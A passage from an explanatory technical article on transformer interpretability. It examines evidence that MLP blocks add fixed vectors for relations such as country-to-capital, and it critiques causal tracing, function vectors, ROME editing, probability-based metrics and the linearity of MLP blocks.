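where $m^{\ell}$ are the outputs the six blocks would have produced on the nonsense prompt. In the original run, layer 19 added $v$ once. The transplant adds it six times and also removes six other vectors, so its effect overstates what one MLP output does.

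Merullo and colleagues also replaced the output of one block at a time. From layer 18 onwards, each replacement improves the average rank of the answer by about the same amount, but does not bring it to the top. A linear readout would give similar improvements if the later layers hardly react to $v$, because the vector then makes the same direct contribution wherever it enters. The similarity also suggests that layer 19's position is not special. Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that several consecutive blocks make similar small updates, which together turn the country into its capital.

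Removing the six outputs is a separate problem, because some of the effect could come from deleting outputs that would have kept "China" on top. The experiments on the nonsense prompts compare the transplant only with the intact model, so they don't rule this out. Deletion alone is unlikely to promote Beijing for China and Paris for France, but it could make it easier for $v$ to do so.

An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the effect of inserting the vector from the effect of deleting the MLP outputs it replaces. The task asks for the colour of an object in a list, and a worked example shows that the answer should start with a capital letter, so the model must turn "brown" into "Brown". GPT-2 Medium gets 41 per cent of these prompts right. With the top third of its MLP blocks removed, accuracy falls to 4.5 per cent. When the uppercasing vector replaces the outputs of those blocks,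 accuracy rises to 29.5 per cent. Insertion alone recovers 25 points, about two thirds of the 36.5 points lost through deletion. Inserting the vector with its sign reversed reduces accuracy to zero.

This is their clearest measurement of what an inserted MLP vector contributes. A fixed vector can replace so many blocks because every prompt in the task needs the same operation. The prompt supplies the colour, and attention can copy it to the last position. The remaining loss of 11.5 points could come from outputs that depend on the prompt, or from a poor choice of vector or strength.

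Merullo and colleagues also removed MLP blocks without replacing them. They removed 24 blocks from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, working from the top down. On the colour task with capitalised answers, accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, to 1 per cent. When the worked example used a lower-case answer, so that the model could copy "brown" from the prompt, accuracy fell by 17 points. (They write both drops as percentages. The first must be in points, because a relative drop of 73 per cent to a final accuracy of 1 per cent would mean the intact model scored under 4 per cent. The second is presumably on the same scale.) The comparison is unusually clean because the prompts differ by a single character. All six models they tested show the same trend, on the capital-cities task as well as the colour task.

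The removal test shows that the upper MLP blocks matter far more when the answer isn't in the prompt. But removing vector addition would have the same effect as removing lookup, so the test can't show which of them the blocks perform. On the colour task, the operation lost is capitalisation. BLOOM's 73-point loss is therefore weak evidence that those 24 blocks store facts.

The choice of score can greatly affect how important a block appears. Without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium gives the capital as its next word for only 5.6 per cent of countries. Replacing the MLP outputs of layers 19 to 23 with the capitals vector raises this to 33.0 per cent. The intact model often fails only because it begins a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and so produces "The" first. In that run, the lens ranks "Poland" first in several late layers before "The" returns to the top. Part of the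 27-point gain therefore comes from changing how the reply begins, and the full figure overstates how much knowledge the patch restored.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the uppercasing vector still works very well, but the effects on capital cities and the past tense are small. Merullo and colleagues chose the vectors and layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, so they may have missed the right layers in GPT-J. GPT-J may also find capital cities in a different way.

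### Which relations a fixed vector can handle

Merullo and colleagues conclude that models use vector addition only for one-to-one relations, in which each argument has its own answer. They examined six more tasks with the lens. In three of them (the kind of animal, a person's nationality and a country's official language), several arguments share an answer. On these tasks the argument never becomes the lens's top token in the middle layers, even though GPT-2 Medium answers 73 per cent of the nationality questions and 71 per cent of the language questions correctly.

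The other three tasks are one-to-one. Adding "un-" to an adjective and forming the third person of a verb show the usual sequence. Noun plurals mostly do not, although GPT-2 Medium gets about half of them right. So a one-to-one task does not always show the sequence. The evidence for the limit also comes from reading layers, which is a weaker test than moving a vector and seeing whether the transfer fails.

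The one-to-one limit is an observation about these models, and a linear readout doesn't explain it. Argentina and Mexico would need identical vectors if adding the same $v$ had to turn both exactly into the vector for Spanish, but the model only has to give "Spanish" the highest logit. Suppose the residual streams for Argentina and Mexico already give Spanish a higher logit than other languages, and the stream for Brazil does the same for Portuguese. Adding a vector that raises the logits of all languages equally can then produce the right answer for all three countries.

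Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, compare a fixed vector with a more flexible linear alternative. Let $s$ be the stream at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer. Let $o$ be the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer, "trumpet". They approximate everything the model does between the two in several ways, including

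$$o \approx s + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The first formula, a translation modelled on Merullo and colleagues' finding, adds the same vector for every subject. The second is a full affine map whose matrix $W$ can stretch, rotate or discard parts of $s$, so the change it makes depends on the subject. $W$ is the average of the model's own derivatives over eight examples of the relation, and the multiplier $\beta$ corrects its scale.

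They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, and counted how often each approximation gives the same next token as the model on new subjects. The full map agrees with the model more often than the translation does in every relation category. For country capitals, it agrees 84 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues' transplant has only a small effect on capitals in GPT-J, so a fixed vector cannot always reproduce a near-linear computation.

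However, this comparison puts vector addition at a disadvantage. Hernandez and colleagues try to replace everything from a middle layer at the subject's position to the last layer at the final position by adding a single vector. Merullo and colleagues add their vector only after attention has brought the country to the final position and the unembedding can decode it. Vector addition might do much better over that shorter stretch.

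*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests another reason for the translation's poor results. A model's state at the word "boat" also records that the word is lower-case, starts with "b" and looks like "coat". The paper argues that Poland-to-Warsaw arithmetic works only within the part of the state that represents meaning. A translation fitted to whole states has to handle the other information too.

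The full map also works for relations that are not one-to-one. Many athletes share a sport, yet the map matches GPT-J on 78 to 81 per cent of athletes, because a matrix can discard the differences between two footballers. But Hernandez and colleagues find a map that reproduces GPT-J's answers for most subjects in only 48 per cent of the relations. For company chief executives, no linear approximation matches the model in more than 6 per cent of cases, even though GPT-J gives the correct name for 69 companies.

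Both parts of the map contribute. Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves only $b$, which gives the same answer for every subject, and agreement averaged over all relations falls from 59 to 17 per cent. Xia (2025) later found, in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, that $W s$ without any added vector reproduces many relations in a set of word analogies, especially changes of word form. If GPT-2 Medium inflects verbs in the same way, that would help explain why the past-tense vector so rarely makes its target the top prediction.

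These agreement rates do not measure how accurately the map predicts the size of an effect. For capitals, the change in $o$ between two subjects is about 4.2 times as large as the averaged derivatives predict, and for three other relations the ratio is between 2.5 and 4.3. Hernandez and colleagues use the same $\beta$ of 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, which gives the right top token often enough but leaves the sizes inaccurate. Scaling up the measured effect of a very small patch would therefore badly underestimate the effect of swapping one country for another. The normalisation layers may partly explain this discrepancy.

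*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains a linear map instead of deriving it from the model, using more examples per relation, and tests the map on subjects it was not trained on. The average reciprocal rank of the correct answer at the best layer ranges from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people, with 0.58 for companies. A linear map can therefore recover a good deal about the answer from the subject's state, but the model may not recover it in the same way, because a trained map can rely on information that the model never uses.

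### Function vectors from attention heads

MLP blocks are not the only source of a vector that can carry a function to another prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, take one from attention heads, in four steps:

1. They run the model on prompts that list ten examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and average each head's output at the last position.
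2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. They patch each head's average output into the shuffled prompts, one head at a time, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. They pick the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, ten of them in GPT-J, and add up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector of that task.

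The averaging removes most of what is specific to any one country, so a function vector mainly contains what the prompts share. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same procedure on 37 tasks to select heads.

Todd and colleagues add the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J. On prompts that contain only a query word, this raises GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, accuracy rises from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. They count only queries that the model answers correctly when given proper examples. On the capitals task, GPT-J reaches 83.2 per cent with the vector. The "capital of" function can therefore be transplanted in GPT-J by adding a vector from attention heads at an early layer, instead of MLP outputs at late layers.

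As in the MLP transplant, the destination prompt supplies the input, but here most of the model still has to run. Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers rather than acting as an offset that turns one word into another. Their best argument is that if adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would return each word to where it started, which is possible only if $v$ is zero. Yet their antonym vector produces correct antonyms 48.2 per cent of the time in GPT-J.

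The argument holds even if the model only needs to rank the right word first, as long as it ranks each query word above its antonym before $v$ is added. Under a linear readout, adding $v$ changes the logit of "small" minus the logit of "big" by the same amount on every prompt. That change would have to be positive when the query is "big" and negative when it is "small". If the model already ranks the antonym above the query word and $v$ only moves other continuations below the antonym, a fixed offset could still succeed.

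They also note that function vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers. They take this as a sign of nonlinear computation, because the residual stream would carry a simple offset to the output equally well from any layer. This inference is too strong, because a fully linear computation can produce the same drop. In the linear chain of amplifying blocks from the previous section, a vector has a much larger effect if it enters early, because more blocks amplify it. The drop shows that later modules have to respond to the vector, but not whether they respond linearly.

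The capitals task is closer to simple addition than the antonyms task is. The top tokens from passing the capitals function vector through the unembedding are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Todd and colleagues built a new vector that matches the original only in the scores of the original's 100 highest-scoring tokens. The new vector reaches 58.1 per cent on capitals, against 83.2 for the original, but only 4.8 per cent on antonyms, against 48.2. Raising the scores of capital names therefore seems to account for a good part of the capitals result. That estimate is unstable, though, because a vector matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens reaches only 29.0 per cent on capitals.

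The late MLP vectors and the early function vectors may be two stages of one process. Attention heads would detect early that the task is to name a capital, and later MLP blocks would then add the vector that Merullo and colleagues found. Neither group tested this, but one could insert a function vector at layer 9 and check whether the late MLP outputs move towards the capitals vector. There is also little theory about why training should produce such vectors. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) tries to supply a theory and describes the original finding as limited to certain recall tasks with single-token answers.

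*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) is the largest recent test, covering 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Nadaf, an independent researcher, computes the vector differently, by subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with examples. The vectors transfer well between different wordings of a task. On the capitals task in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy is 66.5 per cent when the test prompt uses the same wording as the source and 63.2 per cent when it uses a different one.

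Nadaf's main claim is that these vectors can steer a model even where the logit lens does not detect the answer at any layer. His most striking example is capitals in the same Llama model, where steering succeeds in 88.0 per cent of cases but the correct token is among the lens's top ten in at most 5.6 per cent. This gap is probably at least partly an artefact of scoring. Steering counts as successful if the capital appears anywhere in five generated tokens, whereas the lens is scored on the answer's first token at a single position. The 5.6 per cent also comes from the last layer, 32, where the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. It is hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model so rarely has the right capital among its top ten candidates after "The capital of France is".

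The lens score stays below 8 per cent even after steering, when the model produces the right capital in most cases. Either the capital comes after the first token of the reply, or the lens test checks for the wrong form of the token. A two-layer network trained on the same states ranks the answer in its top ten 39.6 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent for a control network trained on shuffled answers. For capitals, the states therefore contain information that the lens misses, and the 82-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much.

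## Restoring MLP outputs in factual recall

The capitals transplants moved a function from one prompt to another, and the destination prompt supplied the argument. Researchers studying factual recall look for the MLP outputs that carry information about the argument itself. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of denoising they call causal tracing to search for these outputs in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

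One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The subject comes before the words that show the answer should be a city. An MLP block at "Needle" can draw only on "The Space Needle", so it can't add a vector that means "give the city". If it helps with the answer, it must do so by adding information about the Space Needle or strengthening information that is already there.

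### Restoring ten blocks at once

Meng and colleagues select 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model gives the right token an average probability of 27.0 per cent. They then corrupt each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and it lowers the average probability to 8.47 per cent. Finally, they restore the MLP outputs from the uncorrupted run at one position and measure how far the probability rises.

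The largest average rise from restoring MLP outputs comes from restoring ten consecutive outputs, centred on layer 17, at the last token of the subject, which raises the probability to 15.0 per cent. Meng and colleagues report an average indirect effect of 6.6 percentage points, about 35 per cent of the total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring attention outputs at the same position has an effect of only 1.6 points. Attention has a larger effect at the last word of the prompt, where restoring ten attention outputs around layer 32 raises the probability to 16.5 per cent.

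The ten-layer window is essential to this result. When Meng and colleagues restored one MLP output at a time, they found "generally negligible effects".

A small effect from one block is roughly what a linear calculation predicts. Suppose the 48 MLP outputs at that position accounted for the whole gap in equal parts. One output would then recover 2 per cent of it and ten would recover 21 per cent. The best window recovers 35 per cent, so the middle layers contribute more than an even share, but not vastly more. (The comparison is rough, because outputs in series overlap and the measure is a probability.)

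The window result shows that these ten outputs together are sufficient for about a third of the recovery while the rest of the subject's information stays corrupted. It doesn't show that any one of the ten blocks stores the fact. The ten blocks may not even have produced the information themselves, because each one computed its clean output from a residual stream in which the subject was intact.

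The best window also varies between prompts. When Meng and colleagues pick the best window of ten consecutive MLP outputs for each prompt, the average probability reaches 23.6 per cent. Choosing the window after seeing the results inflates this figure, but the difference from 15.0 per cent is large enough to suggest that no single range of layers works equally well for all facts.

### Severing the MLP blocks

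Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP blocks need to process the restored information. They restore the whole residual stream at the last subject token in layer $\ell$, which normally lets every later block at that position respond to a clean stream. In the severed version, they freeze the later MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. The stream after layer $L$ is then

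$$r^{L} = r^{\ell}_{\text{clean}} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} a^{k} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} m^{k}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where only the attention outputs $a^k$ can still respond to the patch. If the restored stream already contains what the later layers need, freezing the MLP outputs should make little difference.

When the MLP outputs are frozen, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers has almost no effect, while restoring it in higher layers works nearly as well as it does without freezing. Freezing the attention outputs instead produces no similar difference between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues therefore propose that each middle MLP block takes in a vector that identifies the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. In their account, these properties accumulate over several layers, and attention later copies the sum to the last position. They also conjecture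 that any of the middle blocks could store any given fact equally well.

The test is good evidence that recall depends on the middle MLP blocks processing the subject, but it is weaker evidence for lookup, because blocks that only amplify the subject's information would produce the same transition. In the linear chain from earlier, where the MLP block adds twice its input, restoring the stream before the block gives a score of 3, but freezing the block at its corrupted output of 0 reduces this to 1. Restoring the stream after the block gives 3 either way. With ten such blocks in a row, freezing them all would reduce the score from 59,049 to 1.

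The comparison with attention is also uneven. An MLP block at the last subject token reads only that position, so its input in the unsevered run is fully clean. An attention block there also reads the earlier tokens of the name, which still contain noise. Much of its output is therefore corrupted even without freezing, so freezing it changes less. Attention shows no transition partly because only one position is restored.

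### How probability distorts the shares

Meng and colleagues measure probability. This can make single blocks look negligible and a window look decisive even when every block contributes equally and the logit difference is perfectly linear. Suppose that only two answers are possible, so the probability of the right one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

The logit difference $D$ is $-4$ in the corrupted run and $+4$ in the clean run. Ten MLP blocks work in parallel, and restoring any one of their outputs adds 0.8 to $D$.

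| Outputs restored | $D$ | Probability | Share of logit gap | Share of probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | −3.2 | 3.9% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 3 | −1.6 | 16.8% | 30% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 70% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |

Each output accounts for exactly a tenth of the logit gap, but restoring one recovers only 2.2 per cent of the probability gap. The ten single patches add up to 22 per cent, while restoring all ten together recovers the whole gap. A researcher who measured only probability might conclude that the blocks interact, although they don't. Noising would not reveal the mistake, because corrupting one output in the clean run lowers the probability from 98.2 to 96.1 per cent, which is again 2.2 per cent of the gap.

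Near the midpoint, the change in probability instead overstates the block's share. If the rest of the model has already brought $D$ to $-0.4$, restoring one more output moves it to $+0.4$ and raises the probability from 40 to 60 per cent. This increase is about 20 per cent of the gap, twice the block's true share.

Real prompts can be more extreme than this example. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 per cent. If ten blocks contributed equally to the log-odds of "Seattle", restoring one would raise its probability to only about 0.26 per cent, which recovers 0.2 per cent of the gap.

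The distortion is much milder at the averages that Meng and colleagues report. If a single prompt went from 8.47 to 15.0 per cent in ten equal steps of log-odds, the first step would add about 0.5 points, so the effects of ten single patches would add up to about 5 points instead of 6.5. But an average of 27 per cent can combine prompts near 90 per cent with prompts near zero, so we can't tell from the averages how strong the distortion was on individual prompts.

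A probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's example from indirect object identification, the corrupted run gives the right name an average probability of 3 per cent. One attention head lowers this by 2.2 of the possible 3 points, but that isn't enough for it to stand out from the other heads by their statistical threshold. It does stand out when they use the logit difference.

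Dividing by the starting probability causes the opposite problem. In the ten-block example, restoring one output raises the probability from 1.8 to 3.9 per cent, which one could report as a gain of 118 per cent. Zhang and Nanda examined a similar measure from earlier work on arithmetic. It gives an extremely sharp peak across MLP layers, mainly because it divides by the corrupted run's tiny probability.

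### Noise, swapped subjects and window size

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in a pair have the same length but different answers, so one can add noise to the subject or swap it for the other prompt's subject. With windows of five layers, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaks clearly around layer 16 under noise but has no clear peak under swapping. Across window sizes, the peak is two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Swapping gives a weaker peak on both measures of the effect, logit difference and probability.

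Suppose the readout were linear and noise left every component halfway between its outputs for the two subjects. Compared with adding noise, swapping would then double both the gap in $D$ and the change from each restored output, so both methods would give the same share of the gap. Since the measured shares differ, either noise does not put the components at that midpoint or the readout is not linear.

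Results on indirect object identification give some support to Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that noise puts the model into unfamiliar states. On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they give 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally determine where they attend almost brings back the clean attention pattern when the researchers have swapped a name, but not when they have added noise.

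Noise can also raise the peak for a simpler reason. For every famous landmark, a block might add the same vector, which raises the scores of city names in general. A prompt with a noised subject contains no recognisable landmark, so restoring this vector raises the probability of "Seattle". If the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum, the block adds the vector in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. This could explain part of the gap between the two corruptions when the effect is measured in probability, but not when it is measured as the logit difference between two cities, because a general rise in city scores cancels out.

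For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gives MLP peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise does, so swapping doesn't always give the weaker result. Zhang and Nanda also don't claim that noise results are illusory.

The choice of measure also affects which position looks important. Zhang and Nanda add up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divide by the sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

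| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupt their prompts with noise. With this corruption, measuring effects by logit difference instead of probability gives the middle tokens a larger total effect than the last subject token. The claim that recall depends specifically on the last subject token therefore rests partly on the use of probability.

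Restoring several blocks together has a larger effect than the sum of their single-layer effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the peak effect of a window is 1.40 times the peak sum of single-layer effects for windows of three, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The ten-block example shows that measuring probability can produce such an excess by itself. But Zhang and Nanda typically find an excess of at least 20 per cent across their combinations of window size, corruption and measure, so the use of probability is unlikely to explain all of it.

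They suspect nonlinear effects. Several blocks may jointly perform a computation that none of them can perform alone, or a window may stop corrupted information from flowing through the blocks inside it. However, the flow of corrupted information can produce an excess in a linear system too. Suppose the stream has one coordinate for the subject, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and another for the score. Block A adds the subject coordinate to the score. Block B, which comes later, also adds the subject coordinate but subtracts half of the score it receives. The effects of restoring their outputs are:

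- Restoring A alone gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, because B subtracts half of what A added.
- Restoring B alone gives $0.5$, its clean output.
- Restoring both gives $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, the full clean score.

The window's effect is 1.5 times the sum of the single effects, although the system is linear. If B instead added half of the score it received, the window's effect would be smaller than the sum because of double counting. An excess is therefore evidence that the blocks interact, but it does not show how. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, using windows only when the single effects are small, and attributing the result to the window as a whole.

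### Tests on newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the noise experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs has the largest effects at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also has a large effect.

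Severing gives a different picture. Choe and colleagues froze the attention or MLP outputs in the layers where the restoration effects are most concentrated, and measured how much of the average indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

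By this test, the MLP blocks matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two where restoration had suggested that attention mattered more.

Choe and colleagues consider severing unreliable for attention because information can bypass a frozen block. They therefore replaced the outputs of five consecutive layers with zeros and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. In Qwen, removing early attention outputs lowered this count substantially, so they conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention blocks.

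That conclusion doesn't follow. Without attention to the earlier tokens of the name, an MLP block at "Needle" can't distinguish the Space Needle from any other needle, so recall will fail no matter where the model stores the fact. The results fit equally well with attention assembling the name and MLP blocks then processing it. The effect also isn't confined to Qwen, since removing early attention outputs causes a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B too.

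*Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same broad pattern with attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to approximate the effect of each patch. In every language model it covers, early MLP and attention blocks matter at the subject's tokens, and later blocks matter at the last position. In LLaVA-style models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, only the later blocks at the last position matter.

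### Where tracing points and where edits succeed

Meng and colleagues used editing as a further test of their hypothesis. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. It has two steps:

1. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at the last subject token.
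2. ROME changes the block's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ so that the block produces this vector for the Space Needle, while disturbing its outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

On a standard editing test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time after such an edit. One MLP output can therefore determine the answer, even though restoring the clean output of a single block has almost no effect. The edit has a larger effect because the vector's direction and length are optimised. Under a linear readout, a long enough vector in the right direction will change the answer when applied at any layer that feeds into the prediction. A successful edit therefore doesn't measure how much a block normally contributes.

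Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where edits succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows, using windows of five MLP layers, and tried editing each one at nine different layers. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success is −0.13, and at most other layers it is close to zero. The correlation should be positive if GPT-J stores facts where their tracing effects are largest. The choice of layer explains 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect explains only another 0.1 per cent.

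These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's scores varied little. Its average score is 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last. The last layer alone probably accounts for most of the variance explained by the choice of layer.

But that objection isn't enough to dismiss the result. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL, other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these methods and tasks, the layer explains 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which leaves much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing adds at most 3.2 points. The relationship is strongest, with tracing adding about 3 points, when they fine-tune the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, a task that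 closely resembles causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues still think that causal tracing is informative. In their view, it shows where a model carries information about a fact, but not where an intervention will best change the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers have added, and that many layers could store a fact although only some do. The second suggestion is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle block could store any fact, which would also make edits succeed in many places.

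The two groups disagree about whether this should be surprising. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that rearranging them badly damages a model, so they find their own explanation puzzling. It is less puzzling given that MLP outputs are added to the residual stream. A vector that later blocks leave mostly unchanged can be added at many layers with a similar result, as the capitals vector was in the late layers of GPT-2 Medium. ROME usually edits earlier layers, where more blocks can alter the vector on its way to the output, but its optimiser accounts for their response.

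Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer another explanation from experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each of 2,000 prompts per model, they look for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. A typical prompt asks for Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They send her name through only the chosen layers, and the layers in between receive activations from the same question about Bill Gates.

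The average set has about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector as a step. A third of the sets in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skip at least one layer. In both models, a second search finds an alternative set in more than 80 per cent of cases, and this set is usually longer and ends much deeper. Hochman and colleagues therefore suggest that an edit succeeds when it interferes with a necessary step, whether or not the edited layer contains the fact.

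A model can have alternative sets without keeping backup copies of a fact. In the ten-block example, restoring any six outputs makes the right answer win, while restoring five produces only a tie. That gives 210 minimal sets, although each block makes the same small contribution. Hochman and colleagues also require only that the right answer comes first, so some of their alternative sets could arise in a similar way. The comparison is loose because the layers they patch act in series and their patches cover attention and MLP blocks together. They also acknowledge that the model may not use the deeper routes in an ordinary run.

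### Carrying information and producing it

Restoring a block's output can't show whether the block's own weights produced the information in it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Weight Patching* by copying weights instead of activations. They give the same input to a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions, then copy the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the further-trained model into the base model. They measure how closely the base model's internal state, in a middle or late layer, then matches a direction associated with following the instruction. For comparison, they also copy the same component's activation instead of its weights.

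The linear chain shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose training changed only the earlier module, which now sets the stream to 1 instead of 0. Copying the MLP block's activation still recovers two thirds of the gap, but copying the block's weights recovers nothing because they are the same in both models. Copying the earlier module's weights recovers the whole gap.

Sun and colleagues found a similar split in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In their main example, the model must write in English capital letters. Activation patching gives the highest scores mostly to attention heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers, while weight patching gives higher scores to neurons in early MLP blocks. Disabling a few of the heads that activation patching ranks highest sharply reduces performance, but restoring only those heads recovers little of it. Restoring the early neurons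 that weight patching ranks highest recovers much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal, and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

Weight patching can also miss important blocks. It detects only what training changed, so a block that matters equally in both models scores zero. Sun and colleagues studied instruction following, so their division between early neurons and middle heads may not apply to facts.

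The distinction does apply to the window around layer 17 in GPT-2 XL. The ten blocks could be adding facts about the Space Needle from their own weights, strengthening what layers 0 to 12 had already supplied, or both. Restoring their outputs gives the same recovery in each case. To tell these cases apart, one could train the model on a new fact and then copy the changed weights of those ten blocks into the original. If the original model then gave the new answer, the blocks' weights would be a source of the fact and not just a route for it, at least for facts learned this way.

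## How linear trained MLP blocks are

The ten MLP blocks around layer 17 of GPT-2 XL may store facts about the Space Needle, or they may only transform what earlier layers supplied. If a block is linear, so that $m = A\,N(r) + b$, its outputs on two prompts differ by

$$\Delta m = A\,\Delta N(r)$$

The offset $b$ cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the block applies the same matrix to every input difference. A large patch effect may then lead us to credit the block with a distinction that earlier modules made. Two single-author preprints from 2026 measure how close to linear trained blocks are.

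### How much one matrix explains

Whipp ran GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and recorded the input and output of every MLP block. Least squares gives the matrix and offset that best predict the outputs on 80 per cent of the tokens. Whipp then scored the prediction $\hat{y}$ on the remaining 20 per cent:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

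Here $y$ is the block's true output and $\bar{y}$ its average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Counting blocks from 0, the results are:

| Block | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
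| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of layers and nonlinear function (GELU), yet their profiles are very different. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a block is. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because Pythia's MLP blocks read the residual stream before the same layer's attention block adds its output, and GPT-2's read it after. The variation within each model is better evidence. All twelve blocks of GPT-2 small have the same design, but their scores range from 0.22 to 0.996.

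The profiles barely change when the text is *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, but individual values are less stable. Block 10 of GPT-2 small scores 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and an average of 0.43 when Whipp splits the text into five parts and holds out each in turn.

Training the matrix by gradient descent can make a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear if training stops too early. On block 1 of GPT-2 small, one of the model's most linear blocks, Whipp's trained fit reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution reaches 0.95. Gradient descent learns quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot and slowly along the others. Here the variances differ by a factor of up to 30 million, so the fit needs about 50,000 steps to converge.

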